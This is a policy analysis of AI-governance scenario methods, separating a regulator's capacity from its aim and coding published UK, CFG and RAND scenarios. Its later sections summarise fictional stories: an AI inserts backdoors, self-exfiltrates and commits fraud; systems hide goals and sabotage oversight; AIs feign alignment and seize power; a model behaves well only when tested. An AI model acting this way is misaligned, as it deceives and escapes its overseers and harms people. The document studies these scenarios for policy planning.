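Suppose a team leaves out both misaimed countries and uses Corran and Arden as the ends of a weak-to-strong scale. More powers look good at both ends, and expiry dates look bad at both. Defences outside the regulator look like a stopgap. If they stop a fifth of the attacks the regulator would miss, they remove another 0.2 × 0.76 ≈ 0.15 of the risk in Corran, but only 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06 in Arden. A government would sensibly shift money from these defences to the regulator as the regulator grew.

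In Belmar, the same defences remove 0.2 × 0.91 ≈ 0.18 of the risk, more than in Corran, so a strong regulator is no longer a reason to cut them. Expiry dates become worth having if renewal includes a check on aim. Giving the regulator more powers goes from being the safest option to the one most likely to backfire.

An independent review is also easier to justify for Belmar than for Arden. Suppose a review can move up to 0.3 of a regulator's effort, onto the decisive hazard if the reviewers are right and away from it if they are wrong. Arden has only 0.2 of its effort left to move onto biological weapons, so it gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from a correct review and loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from a mistaken one. It benefits on average only if the reviewers are right more than 60 per cent of the time. Belmar has only 0.1 of its effort on the hazard, so it gains 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from a correct review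 and loses 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from a mistaken one. It benefits on average if the reviewers are right more than 25 per cent of the time.

A government with a strong regulator may not know which of the two countries it is running. Let q be the chance that it is Belmar, and suppose it can afford either another 0.1 of capacity or the outside defences:

expected gain from capacity = 0.08 × (1 − q) + 0.01 × q

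expected gain from defences = 0.056 × (1 − q) + 0.182 × q

The defences are the better choice when q is above about 12 per cent. If they stopped only a tenth of the attacks that the regulator would miss, q would have to exceed 39 per cent. These thresholds depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that the two options cost the same. But they show that a team can think Belmar unlikely and still choose differently because of it.

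A team that does not want to guess q can use a decision rule instead. Mengesha and colleagues describe a "no-regret" rule, which favours measures that help in many scenarios without backfiring. On the weak-to-strong scale, this rule would favour more powers, but it would count against them once Belmar was added to the scenarios. In Mengesha and colleagues' small pilot, most decision rules ranked government capabilities almost identically. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing a model already in use over mobilising institutions, the capability that ranked first under most other rules.

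### The OECD's 2024 matrix

The OECD has its own two-by-two for global AI governance. One axis is safety and responsibility, and the other is inclusion and access.

| | Low inclusion and access | High inclusion and access |
|---|---|---|
| **High safety and responsibility** | Suboptimal | Ideal |
| **Low safety and responsibility** | Worst case | Suboptimal |

The OECD's Global Strategy Group used the scenarios to structure its meeting on 15 and 16 October 2024. The OECD invited businesses, trade unions and non-member countries to part of the meeting, and the discussion focused on emerging and developing economies. Work by the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures was a key input, according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2024).

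Both axes concern what global governance prioritises, so the matrix shows more about aim than a weak-to-strong scale would. In each suboptimal future, the system pursues one goal at the expense of the other. For example, rich countries might agree on strict safety tests that poorer countries cannot afford. Someone who wants fair access would call that system capable but misaimed, while someone who wants to prevent mass-casualty misuse might be satisfied with it. The OECD does not have to choose between these views, which suits an organisation whose members have different priorities.

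Capacity has no axis of its own. The two dimensions are goals that governance can "prioritise", but in the worst case it achieves neither, and a system can prioritise safety without achieving it. Corran would be hard to place because its priorities belong in a row with high safety, but its results may belong in the worst case, alongside a powerful system that prioritised neither goal. Corran needs more inspectors, whereas the powerful system needs different priorities.

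"Safety and responsibility" is also broad enough to cover both pathogens and faked images, so Arden and Belmar could end up in the same cell. A team with a narrower objective would have to divide that axis by hazard.

### Objections to the matrix

Capacity and aim take up both axes, leaving none for the speed of AI progress or relations between great powers. This is the wrong matrix for a team that mainly wants to know how a race between the United States and China might end. The OECD partly solved the problem by discussing market competition and global power in all four of its scenarios, but a theme that appears in every scenario is harder to test than one that varies between them. Designs with more than two axes can vary all these factors, though they are somewhat less clear.

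Another objection is that "well aimed" and "misaimed" are too crude. A regulator may target the right hazard but the wrong actor. Members of the expert group told the OECD (2024) at a June meeting that AI rules tend to cover developers but largely leave out the companies that supply computing power. One compared those suppliers to banks, which can suspend an account after a suspicious transaction. A regulator with that gap needs authority over more firms, whereas Belmar needs to reassign its inspectors. A team can keep two columns if it states which component of aim is wrong in each misaimed story.

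Even then, people may disagree about which column applies. The EPA's priorities matched the public's view of the risks, not that of the agency's own experts. Someone who thinks a democratic agency should follow public concern could call the EPA well aimed.

Regimes also move between cells, sometimes without changing their rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft assumed that developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power and data in the first stage of training. If improvements start to come from elsewhere, a regulator that watches only the largest training runs will gradually miss more of the danger. Scenarios therefore cannot treat AI progress only as background, because it can change which rules are well aimed.

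Poudyal found a similar decline when applying the universities' policies to more independent AI. The documents provided an accountable way to decide 16 of 25 cases in which AI assisted a person, 4 of 25 in which a person delegated a task to it, and none of the 25 in which it acted largely on its own. A single researcher scored every case, and the study tested documents rather than what staff would do.

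A team can build this movement into its stories by treating each cell as a starting point. One story might begin in Arden and drift towards Belmar over five years as attackers turn to small models that the licensing rules do not cover, even though the regulator meets its inspection targets every year.

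## Scenario methods with more than two axes

A team that uses governance capacity and governance aim as its two axes needs more axes to vary anything else, but each yes-or-no factor it adds doubles the number of possible futures. Three factors give eight futures, and ten give 1,024. That is too many to write or read, so the team has to discard most of the combinations, and it can easily discard those in which governance is capable but has the wrong aim.

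Morphological analysis is a systematic way to discard inconsistent combinations of factors. Several people developed it independently around 1970, according to Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher at the University of Stuttgart. Its central idea is pairwise consistency. Experts take two factors at a time and decide which of their states could occur together, rather than judging whole futures.

Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 possible futures, which is far too many to ask experts about, but only 180 pairs of states to check. If the experts rule out one pair, such as a worldwide ban on large AI models together with rapid growth in their size, they eliminate every future that contains it, which is 256 futures, or a quarter of the total. This makes the method fast, but it also means that one bad judgement can wrongly remove many futures.

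### The UK government's two sets of AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick project for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team chose five critical uncertainties as axes: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Combining the two extreme outcomes on each axis gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

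The team also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. Two of the five scenarios scored 5 for capability. One scored 5 for access and 1 for safety, while the other scored 1 for access and 4 for safety. A two-by-two grid of capability and access could have included both, but the people writing the scenarios would have had to choose the level of safety in each.

None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation. They were policy-free, and the team had deliberately avoided largely benign futures. That suits a stress test, but the set can't be used to examine how a policy would fare in a cooperative world.

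The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (updated June 2026) has six axes, each a five-point scale with both ends described. The ends are relative to the present, so a 1 for adoption still means that people use AI widely. The sixth axis, labour displacement, is new. The earlier scenarios included AI's effect on jobs in the adoption axis. After peer reviewers commented on the axes, the office separated the two to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

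This is a close precedent for separating capacity from aim. Adoption and displacement tend to rise together, since a firm that uses no AI will not replace anyone with it. Yet two of the new scenarios, both with similar AI systems and a good deal of adoption, differ in whether AI mostly assists or mostly replaces workers. They would have been close together on the old axis, although a labour ministry would need different policies for each.

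The same review also combined two subjects, placing constraints on AI, such as shortages of computing power, under capability because the two are more directly related. So of the axes that covered two things, the office split only the one whose combined score could mislead a user.

Splitting one axis into two doubles the number of extreme combinations from 32 to 64, but the office still published five stories. Its readers have one more score to look at in each story and one more short passage to read.

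An assumed correlation can still exclude a future from the set of scenarios. The office says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is expensive or if laws and organisations hinder adoption. A department planning for that combination would have to write the scenario itself.

### CFG's nine yes-or-no factors

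For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI. It then cut the list to nine, looking for parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped a public backlash against AI as too far upstream, because a backlash would matter mainly by making a slowdown or a treaty more likely. It dropped job losses as too far downstream, because they depend largely on how well AI systems can work on their own. The UK office treated a similar link between job losses and another listed factor as a reason to give job losses an axis.

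CFG defined each of the nine so that the answer could only be yes or no:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks
- AI can at least triple the speed of AI research
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse
- a method exists for keeping very capable AI aligned with its developer's goals
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
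- anyone can download a very large model
- the United States and China have both launched huge projects to beat each other
- a binding multilateral agreement restricts advanced AI

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explained four of its rules.

| Combination removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| No AI-driven research boom and no reliable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
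| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement | The two leads contradict each other |
| Very large downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| An arms race without an AI-driven research boom | Governments would have too little reason to race |

These four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG then grouped what remained into about ten archetypes. If changing a parameter did not fundamentally alter a story, CFG merged the variation into another scenario. After several rounds of comments from outside experts, it published five main scenarios with alternative endings.

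### What it costs to split governance

Among CFG's nine factors, the multilateral agreement is the closest to a governance factor. If a team treats "yes" on this factor as high governance capacity and adds a separate yes-or-no factor for whether the agreement targets the decisive hazard, the number of combinations doubles to 1,024.

The team can avoid part of that increase, because an agreement that does not exist has no aim. Half of the 512 combinations have no agreement and can stay as they are. The other 256 each split into a well-aimed and a misaimed version:

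256 + (256 × 2) = 768

CFG's four rules would reduce the 768 combinations to 330, which is 120 more than without the split. The extra work for experts is smaller than these totals suggest, because they would check 160 pairs of states instead of 144.

The shortcut works only if "low capacity" means almost no capacity. Corran's regulator is weak but exists, so its aim still matters. A team that expects weak regulators to matter, or to grow, should evaluate all 1,024 combinations.

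The number of published scenarios can stay the same, but one of the final five or six has to describe a misaimed regime in place of some other future.

### How a filter can delete Belmar

Even a team that starts with separate factors can end up with a single scale again. If an expert rules out the pair "agreement exists" and "misaimed" in the 768-combination design, that removes 256 futures and leaves 512, as many as before the split. Every remaining agreement is well aimed, so the new factor no longer distinguishes between futures.

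The pair is not a contradiction, though an expert might rule it out as inconsistent on the theory that able institutions learn by noticing their mistakes. CFG's rule about the two leads is closer to excluding a contradiction, because an American developer cannot be both a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

Plausibility is harder to argue about because it is a matter of degree. Even a fairly strong correlation between capacity and aim would leave many exceptions, as the comparison of state capacity with democracy showed. Still, someone who has mostly seen good administration and good priorities together may find Belmar far-fetched. CFG acknowledges that such judgements depend on who makes them.

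Filtering scenarios for relevance can remove Belmar even if everyone finds it plausible. CFG says it left out the combination of downloadable models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse were more useful for policy and a smaller set of scenarios was easier to manage. By similar reasoning, a team could treat a treaty aimed at the wrong hazard as much the same as no treaty, since the attack succeeds either way. That may be true for a historian of the attack, but it is false for a government deciding what to do beforehand, because a country with no regulator has to build one, while Belmar has to move its inspectors.

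Grouping carries a similar risk. Belmar's story resembles Arden's until the outbreak and Dellin's afterwards, so it could easily be merged with either. A vote for the most diverse scenarios could also exclude it.

A team may also drop aim before it applies the filters. If it selects factors for causal independence, as CFG did, it could decide that a regulator's aim merely follows from public opinion.

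A team can guard against these losses by publishing each deletion with its reason, so that outsiders can object. CFG's early drafts assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. After outside reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long stand-off, CFG published both endings. A more direct safeguard is to reserve a place for one capable but misaimed regime before filtering begins, and to drop it only if someone shows that the combination is impossible.

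### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), a well-known scenario set in climate research, do include a capable but misaimed regime. They are five accounts of how societies could develop during this century. Researchers combine them with climate models and different climate policies to study emissions and damage. CFG names the SSPs among the projects that inspired its own.

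In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) built the pathways backwards from two outcomes: how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). High and low values of each gave four futures, and they added a fifth in the middle. They then asked experts what would make mitigation or adaptation hard, and wrote a story for each future, revising it until it led to the intended outcome. They left climate policy out of the stories.

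The pathways cover many factors, from birth rates to farming. Institutions, policy orientation and environmental policy have separate entries.

| Pathway | Institutions | Policy orientation | Environmental policy | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Effective nationally and internationally | Sustainable development | Better management of local and global problems | Easy | Easy |
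| SSP2, middle of the road | Uneven, modestly effective | Weak focus on sustainability | Moderate success with local pollution | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Weak globally, dominated by national governments | Security | Low priority | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, inequality | Effective for political and business elites | Benefit of those elites | Local problems in richer areas | Easy | Hard |
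| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Increasingly effective | Economic development, free markets, education and health | Local problems, with little concern for global ones | Hard | Easy |

SSP5 is a capable but misaimed regime if the reference objective is to limit global warming. Its institutions keep improving, clean up local pollution and invest heavily in health and education, while the world burns fossil fuels and does little about global environmental damage. If the objective is to end poverty, the same regime is well aimed, since incomes rise quickly and inequality falls sharply. SSP4's institutions also work well, but they serve the wrong people if the objective is broad prosperity. In the terms used to score Belmar, SSP4 is misaimed on the beneficiary and SSP5 on the hazard.

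The SSP4 and SSP5 entries for institutions mix some aim into what looks like a measure of capacity. The full SSP5 entry adds that institutions are oriented towards competitive markets, and the SSP4 entry specifies whom they serve. An analyst therefore could not use that row as a score for capacity alone.

Starting from outcomes probably helped keep SSP5 in the scenario set. The design called for a world in which adaptation was easy and mitigation was hard. Good institutions make adaptation easier, so the scenario had to include them and also explain why they did not make mitigation easy. One explanation was that their effort was misdirected. A team that had started with "strong" and "weak" climate governance would not have needed such an explanation.

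An AI scenario team could copy this approach by using one axis for how hard it is to prevent an AI-assisted attack and another for how hard it is to cope with one. The scenario where prevention is hard and coping is easy would be set in a country that has good hospitals and an able civil service but fails to stop attackers. Belmar would fit if its health service were as good as its inspectors, and so would a country where dangerous models were already free to download. Since these two countries would fail to stop attackers for different reasons, the team would still need to state the cause in each scenario.

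O'Neill and colleagues also describe combinations that their five pathways leave out. One is a rich, fast-growing world with low social and environmental sustainability, which they suggest could be a variant of SSP4. Naming such gaps takes a few lines and lets users fill the ones that matter to them.

### Cross-impact balances

Pairwise filtering treats two states as either compatible or not. In cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, analysts instead rate how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others, usually from −3 to +3. A computer then searches for scenarios in which the influences support one another.

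A small example has three factors: a regulator's capacity (high or low), its aim (pathogens or faked images), and the public's main worry (also pathogens or faked images). Experts rate the influences on aim as follows.

| Influence | Towards pathogens | Towards faked images |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity | +1 | −1 |
| Low capacity | 0 | 0 |
| Public worries about pathogens | +2 | −2 |
| Public worries about faked images | −2 | +2 |

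The experts thus accept that able regulators tend to aim better, but they think public opinion matters more. They also think people worry about whatever inspectors keep finding, so each aim's effect is scored +1 on the matching public worry and −1 on the other. Capacity can be high or low because it depends on the country's wealth, which is outside the example.

To test Belmar, the team adds up the influences of high capacity and a public that worries about images:

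pathogens: 1 − 2 = −1

faked images: −1 + 2 = +1

Faked images score higher, and Belmar's regulator works on those. Its work in turn favours public worry about images. The scenario is consistent because every factor is in the state that the others favour most.

Now suppose the regulator works on pathogens while the public worries about images. The sums for aim are the same as before, so they still favour images. The regulator would be under pressure to change, so the scenario fails the test. The four combinations out of eight that pass are Arden, Belmar, Corran and Dellin. In each, the public shares the regulator's priorities.

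Belmar passes even though the experts believe that capacity improves aim. A pairwise filter might have deleted Belmar because of that belief alone. Here the belief is one of several influences, and a stronger one outweighs it.

A different rating could still remove Belmar. If the experts thought high capacity deserved +3 for pathogens and −3 for images, the sums would be 3 − 2 = +1 and −3 + 2 = −1, and Belmar would fail. With ratings of +2 and −2, the sums would tie at 0, and Belmar would pass. Someone who expects able regulators to correct themselves and someone who does not therefore disagree about whether one number is above 2, and they can look for evidence about it, such as how often regulators have changed their priorities without public pressure.

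The method takes more work because the influence of public worry on aim and the influence of aim on public worry need separate ratings. Nine yes-or-no factors need 288 ratings, and a tenth brings the total to 360. The ratings can also look more exact than the opinions they are based on. A consistent scenario would tend to persist if it came about, but it may still be unlikely.

### What the earlier emissions scenarios left out

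Researchers have used cross-impact balances to check the scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published the report in 2000. It has four storylines, from which modelling teams produced 40 scenarios. O'Neill and colleagues note that people usually describe the set by two contrasts: economic against environmental priorities, and global against regional development. The set therefore resembles a two-by-two with many variations inside each cell.

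*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) found that the IPCC's storylines varied widely in internal consistency and, as a set, underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development. Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier stage of the work in more detail. She found that some futures with very high emissions, possibly higher than any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent. They stayed consistent when she changed the expert judgements behind them, so the result did not depend on one doubtful rating.

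While approving the summary for policymakers, the IPCC also merged two groups of high-carbon scenarios into a single fossil-intensive group. One group had relied on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas. A policymaker who read only the summary would not have seen this distinction.

Schweizer argues that people's visions of the future stay too close to current trends. She recommends making energy and emissions policies explicit factors, so that a team has to consider what happens when those policies change. She reports that stronger global environmental policy made the low-emission futures much more consistent, a relationship that a team could miss if it didn't include policy as an explicit factor.

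These findings concern carbon, so they cannot show that AI scenario teams have overlooked misaimed regulators. But the IPCC team was experienced, and its scenarios guided climate research for years. If that team could miss a group of consistent futures that mattered to policy, a small team with a few months to study AI could too.

### Covering more futures without writing more stories

More axes help only if people can still use the result. The Californian water managers found computer-selected scenarios hard to explain. The UK office publishes a six-pointed chart for each of its five scenarios, so readers have 30 scores to compare. A two-by-two has four cells and two labels on each axis, so a minister can remember it after the meeting.

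A team can choose a few stories that together include every pair of states from different factors, instead of writing a story for every combination. With three yes-or-no factors, four stories are enough.

| Story | Capacity | Aim | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | High | Well aimed | Slow |
| Belmar | High | Misaimed | Fast |
| Corran | Low | Well aimed | Fast |
| Dellin | Low | Misaimed | Slow |

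High and low capacity each appear once with each aim and once with each speed of AI progress, and each aim appears with both speeds. The team has added AI progress to the matrix without writing a fifth story, which partly answers the complaint that capacity and aim use up both axes.

The number of stories needed grows slowly after that. Five stories can include every pair of states for up to four yes-or-no factors, and six can do so for up to ten. Six would be enough for CFG's nine factors plus a separate one for aim, if every pair were possible. The UK's five stories cannot include every pair of extremes on six axes, but six stories could.

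Comparing pairs of scenarios does not answer every question, though. The table includes Belmar only with fast AI progress, so if Belmar suffers an outbreak, a reader cannot tell whether slower progress would have given the regulator time to notice its mistake. The answer depends on three factors at once, and the team would have to write a slow Belmar to find out. For a government with a strong regulator, the slow Belmar would probably be more useful than Dellin, because the choice between hiring inspectors and reassigning them could depend on how much time there is.

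## Which published AI futures show capable but misaimed governance

Of 27 published stories about the future of AI, only one clearly shows a powerful regime working on the wrong problem, and another seven show one in part. In the clear case, the United States restricts open-weight models after a wave of deepfakes, and Europe ends up dependent on a few American companies that can threaten to leave.

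Nine of the stories come from the UK Government Office for Science, twelve from CFG and six from RAND. The count therefore reflects what three organisations chose to write for policymakers, not how common such regimes are or will be.

### The coding rule

A story is a clear case if it meets three conditions.

1. The regime changes what people or companies do on a large scale.
2. Its effort misses the hazard that proves decisive in the story.
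3. The story links that miss to harm.

Belmar meets all three. A story that at least arguably meets two of the conditions is a partial case.

The second condition uses the main harm in each story as the reference objective. This is fair to scenario sets with different goals, but hindsight can influence the choice of objective, so a second count uses an objective fixed in advance.

Powerful governments can also fail in ways that the rule leaves out. A hostile government inflicts the harm itself. A late one targets the right hazard after the damage is done, and one with poor enforcement targets the right hazard but cannot make people comply. On the broad definition used so far, a hostile government also counts as capable but misaimed if the objective is to protect the people it attacks. But the remedies differ. Belmar needs to move its inspectors, a late government needs earlier warning, one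 with poor enforcement needs more inspectors, and a hostile one needs limits on its power.

### The three publishers and their axes

The Government Office for Science wrote its 2023 scenarios and their 2026 update so that British departments could test policies. Both sets are policy-free, so neither could include a misaimed British regulator, but they can still show misaimed governance by foreign governments or companies.

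CFG's scenarios, built from nine yes-or-no factors, come in two versions, a website (Centre for Future Generations, *The future of AI*) and a paper (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Advanced AI*). Both are meant to help policymakers prepare, and the website focuses particularly on threats to the EU's economic security. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. The count includes the paper's ten endings. It also includes the website's two endings to "Big AI", because the plot there differs from the paper's.

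*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) is RAND's set of scenarios. It is meant to make American policymakers think about AGI and world order. RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters and income from its operations. The team drafted the scenarios from the research literature, then tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. It chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood.

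RAND's matrix crosses the number of actors developing AGI with who gains power as a result.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

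The horizontal axis has four outcomes because the interviewees disliked a simple choice between the United States winning and losing. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes influence each other. If training becomes cheap, for example, more actors can build AGI and the United States will find it harder to dominate.

Neither axis describes governance. The column where AGI is halted comes closest, but it contains a treaty in one row and a war in the other.

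The other sets also lack an axis for aim. CFG's published chart plots the speed of AI progress against how concentrated its development is. On the UK's 2026 axis for global cooperation, a world scores highest if nations agree on shared standards for governing AI, regardless of whether those standards cover faked images or pathogens.

### The count

| Set | What the axes measure | Clear | Partial | Absent |
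|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 (four of five stories) | Capability, access, safety, use, cooperation | – | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI; AI Disrupts the Workforce; AI "Wild West" |
| UK, 2026 | The same, plus labour displacement | – | Transformation Economy; Take-Off | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth |
| CFG, paper | Speed, concentration | – | Unstable Pause; Loss of Control | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem; The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail; Licensed Utopia; Hot War; Multipolar World; The Cognitive Revolution |
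| CFG, website ("Big AI" only) | Speed, concentration | Silicon Blackmail | The Agent Economy | – |
| RAND, 2025 (six of eight stories) | Number of actors, who gains power | – | Authoritarian Advantage | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier; The Corked Bottle; The New '90s |
| OECD, 2024 | Safety, access | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The OECD's four futures are outside the count because neither of their axes measures capacity.

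Nineteen stories do not show capable but misaimed governance, for different reasons. In seven, governance is weak or missing. In five, a strong regime has the right target, and in three, no single harm dominates. Of the other four, two involve poor enforcement, one a late response and one hostile governments.

The sample is not exhaustive, and its stories are not independent. The twelve CFG endings share characters and events, so one editorial decision can change several rows.

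### A ban on open models

In the website's version of "Big AI", OmniAI, an invented company, is the leading American developer of open-weight models. In early 2026, its new model disappoints and its investors want more profit, so it stops releasing its best work. People then use open-weight models to make a wave of deepfakes, some of them targeting the president. Executives from the big AI companies, including OmniAI, tell the president that releasing weights gives anyone a powerful tool without safeguards. Critics accuse them of using regulation to shut out competitors, but the White House starts drafting restrictions.

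In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, the US president issues an executive order in 2027. It effectively bars cloud companies from hosting any training run for an open-weight model that uses more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The order applies abroad, and Washington threatens tighter controls on chip exports to enforce it. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties under its own technology laws, and two of the five dominant American companies suspend their European operations.

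By 2028, offices across Europe rely on the three remaining companies. Few open models are left, and Europeans distrust Chinese ones. The companies hint that they might leave too, which could cripple the continent's competitiveness overnight. The Commission refuses to weaken its rules, and within weeks the companies begin to pause their services.

This meets all three conditions. The order changes what cloud companies will host, it targets the misuse of open models, and the decisive harm comes from the power of closed models. The Centre for Future Generations links the order to that harm by listing the loss of open alternatives among the reasons Europe is trapped.

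But it is only one of the reasons. The dominant companies also control cloud computing, phone software and office tools, and few rivals can afford to train a competing model. OmniAI had closed its best models before any ban, so Europe might have become dependent anyway.

Washington might also deny that it made a mistake. It issued the order to speed up American AI research and protect national security, and the American economy does accelerate. For a government with those goals, European dependence could be a side effect or even an advantage. The order is clearly misaimed only if the objective includes keeping AI companies from gaining power over governments.

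The website's other ending, "The Agent Economy", has a similar but more limited ban. The United States prohibits the open release of models above 10²⁶ FLOP but does not stop Europeans from training their own. The EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company builds one that rivals most American systems. One American company leaves and four stay, but dissatisfied users can often switch to another provider.

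The two endings fit the earlier finding that stronger enforcement can make a badly aimed rule more harmful. They do not prove it, even within the fiction, because Europe also has a successful developer in the milder ending. "The Agent Economy" is a partial case because its main losers are office workers whose tasks AI takes over, and the story does not present the ban as the cause.

The paper's "Silicon Blackmail" has the same title but a different plot. Özcan and colleagues mention the deepfakes and the American move against open models in their summary, but no ban appears in the events that follow. Instead, three companies come to control about 85 per cent of the market. When the EU tries to strengthen data protection, they warn that they might withdraw, and the EU weakens its proposal. They later make similar threats to American states that want audits of AI used in hiring and lending.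 These governments have reasonable aims but too little power over the companies, so the story shows an absence of capable governance. A coder who read only the summaries would have counted both versions as clear cases of capable but misaimed governance.

### A pact that leaves research running

The regulator's mistake in CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario is harder to classify. A fictional company, FrontierAI, voluntarily submits its newest model, Nova, to the American government's AI testing centre. The testers find that Nova could greatly speed up pathogen development if someone got past its safeguards. They ask for more time, the company waits, and the centre conditionally approves a staged release in September 2027.

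Nova has already inserted backdoors, or hidden entry points, into the company's systems while helping engineers with cybersecurity. After the release, a user keeps pressing it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its backdoors, copies itself to rented servers and raises about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. Senior people resign from both the company and the government's testing body.

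The testers were looking for risks to national security, and it is unclear from the story whether they also checked for backdoors. If they did not check, their aim was wrong, but if they checked and found nothing, they lacked the expertise or the tools. The episode comes before both endings and is not counted separately.

A better candidate comes in 2029, when EthosAI, another invented developer, announces that it can no longer release its newest model safely, because one successful jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past them, someone who tried 14 times would more likely than not succeed at least once.

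EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally, because it fears that people could lose control of a system during training. The two governments instead agree only to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models, ban open models above 10²⁷ FLOP and tighten security at data centres. Internal and military development continues.

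In the ending "Unstable Pause", this pact works as intended but hinders safety research. Academics and safety institutes outside the United States cannot study the newest models, so they test their ideas on older ones that may not be sophisticated enough to hide deception. Some experts propose giving the newest models to a few trusted outsiders, but both governments worry about exposing military secrets. Most new systems also stop reasoning in text people can read, which makes them harder to inspect.

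By 2031, FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of AI researchers, each working about fifty times as fast as a human. The American president allows a limited fleet of them to work in classified government facilities for a year, and China does the same within days.

"Unstable Pause" is only a partial case of capable but misaimed governance. Its pact is strong and explicitly aimed at terrorism, while the greatest remaining dangers come from internal and military systems. The pact also directly hinders work on one of those dangers. But no disaster has happened by the end of the scenario, and the slow research is partly due to the change in how models reason.

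The pact also comes before a much happier ending, "Licensed Utopia", in which FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside its models and an international treaty later requires licences, audits and inspections. So countries that start with the same narrow rule can still avoid disaster if researchers solve the neglected problem in time.

### Other partial cases

In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a scenario from the UK Government Office for Science, a company launches what it calls AGI. The system passes every agreed check, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well or merely recognises that they are testing it. Any fault is in the measured proxy, since passing the tests may not show that the system is safe. The scenario ends in 2030 with the danger unresolved.

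The 2026 story "Take-Off" has a more powerful regime. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the most advanced systems. Close allies get limited access months later, and the public later still. Developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to prevent misuse. But the leading system has secretly acquired goals of its own. It already runs critical systems and sabotages work that might limit its freedom. Officials who fear losing to China dismiss warnings.

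The partnership controls who can use the system much better than it controls what the system does. The Government Office for Science describes the worst harm only in its outlook for the 2030s, so it is unclear whether the third condition is met.

"Transformation Economy" is the weakest of the partial cases. Its AI systems generally behave as intended, and the American government has considerable influence over the companies that make them. The main harm is economic, since only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs and most of the profits leave Britain. However, the story credits technical research with making the systems safe, and it does not say what the American government wants to achieve with its influence.

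The 2023 story "AI Disrupts the Workforce" describes a similar harm but has no regulator to assess. The Government Office for Science concludes from it that serious economic harm is possible even if technical safety measures work and misuse is rare, so policymakers need to look beyond controlling AI systems. The same lesson would apply to Belmar.

In CFG's "Take-off" scenario, terrorists use Sage Medium, an open model, to plan an attack with an engineered virus. They find a laboratory that still makes DNA without screening its orders, and release the virus at an airport. Cancelled flights and a lockdown contain it, though a few people die. Governments then crack down on biological laboratories, monitor wastewater, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection equipment in public buildings.

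In the ending "Loss of Control", AI systems that had pretended to share human goals assassinate dozens of leaders within a day in 2032 and go on to take over the world. Governments had put great effort into biosecurity, but Özcan and colleagues never suggest that this drew attention away from AI. Most safety researchers in the story believe they have already solved AI safety, and governments might have neglected it even without the earlier biological attack.

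### Late, hostile and poorly enforced power

CFG's "Decentralised Mayhem" shows a late regime, though it resembles the misaimed ones. In 2027, OmniAI releases an open-weight agent with safeguards meant to resist tampering. Campaigners ask for regulation, but governments do nothing because they value open models for public services. That December, a research group removes the safeguards without weakening the model, and criminals use the resulting versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

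The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban targets the right hazard, but nobody can recall the copies already online. The website's "Big AI" has a similar ban at the same threshold, which helps to trap Europe in one ending and does much less damage in the other. A scenario builder therefore cannot tell from a rule's wording alone whether it is well aimed.

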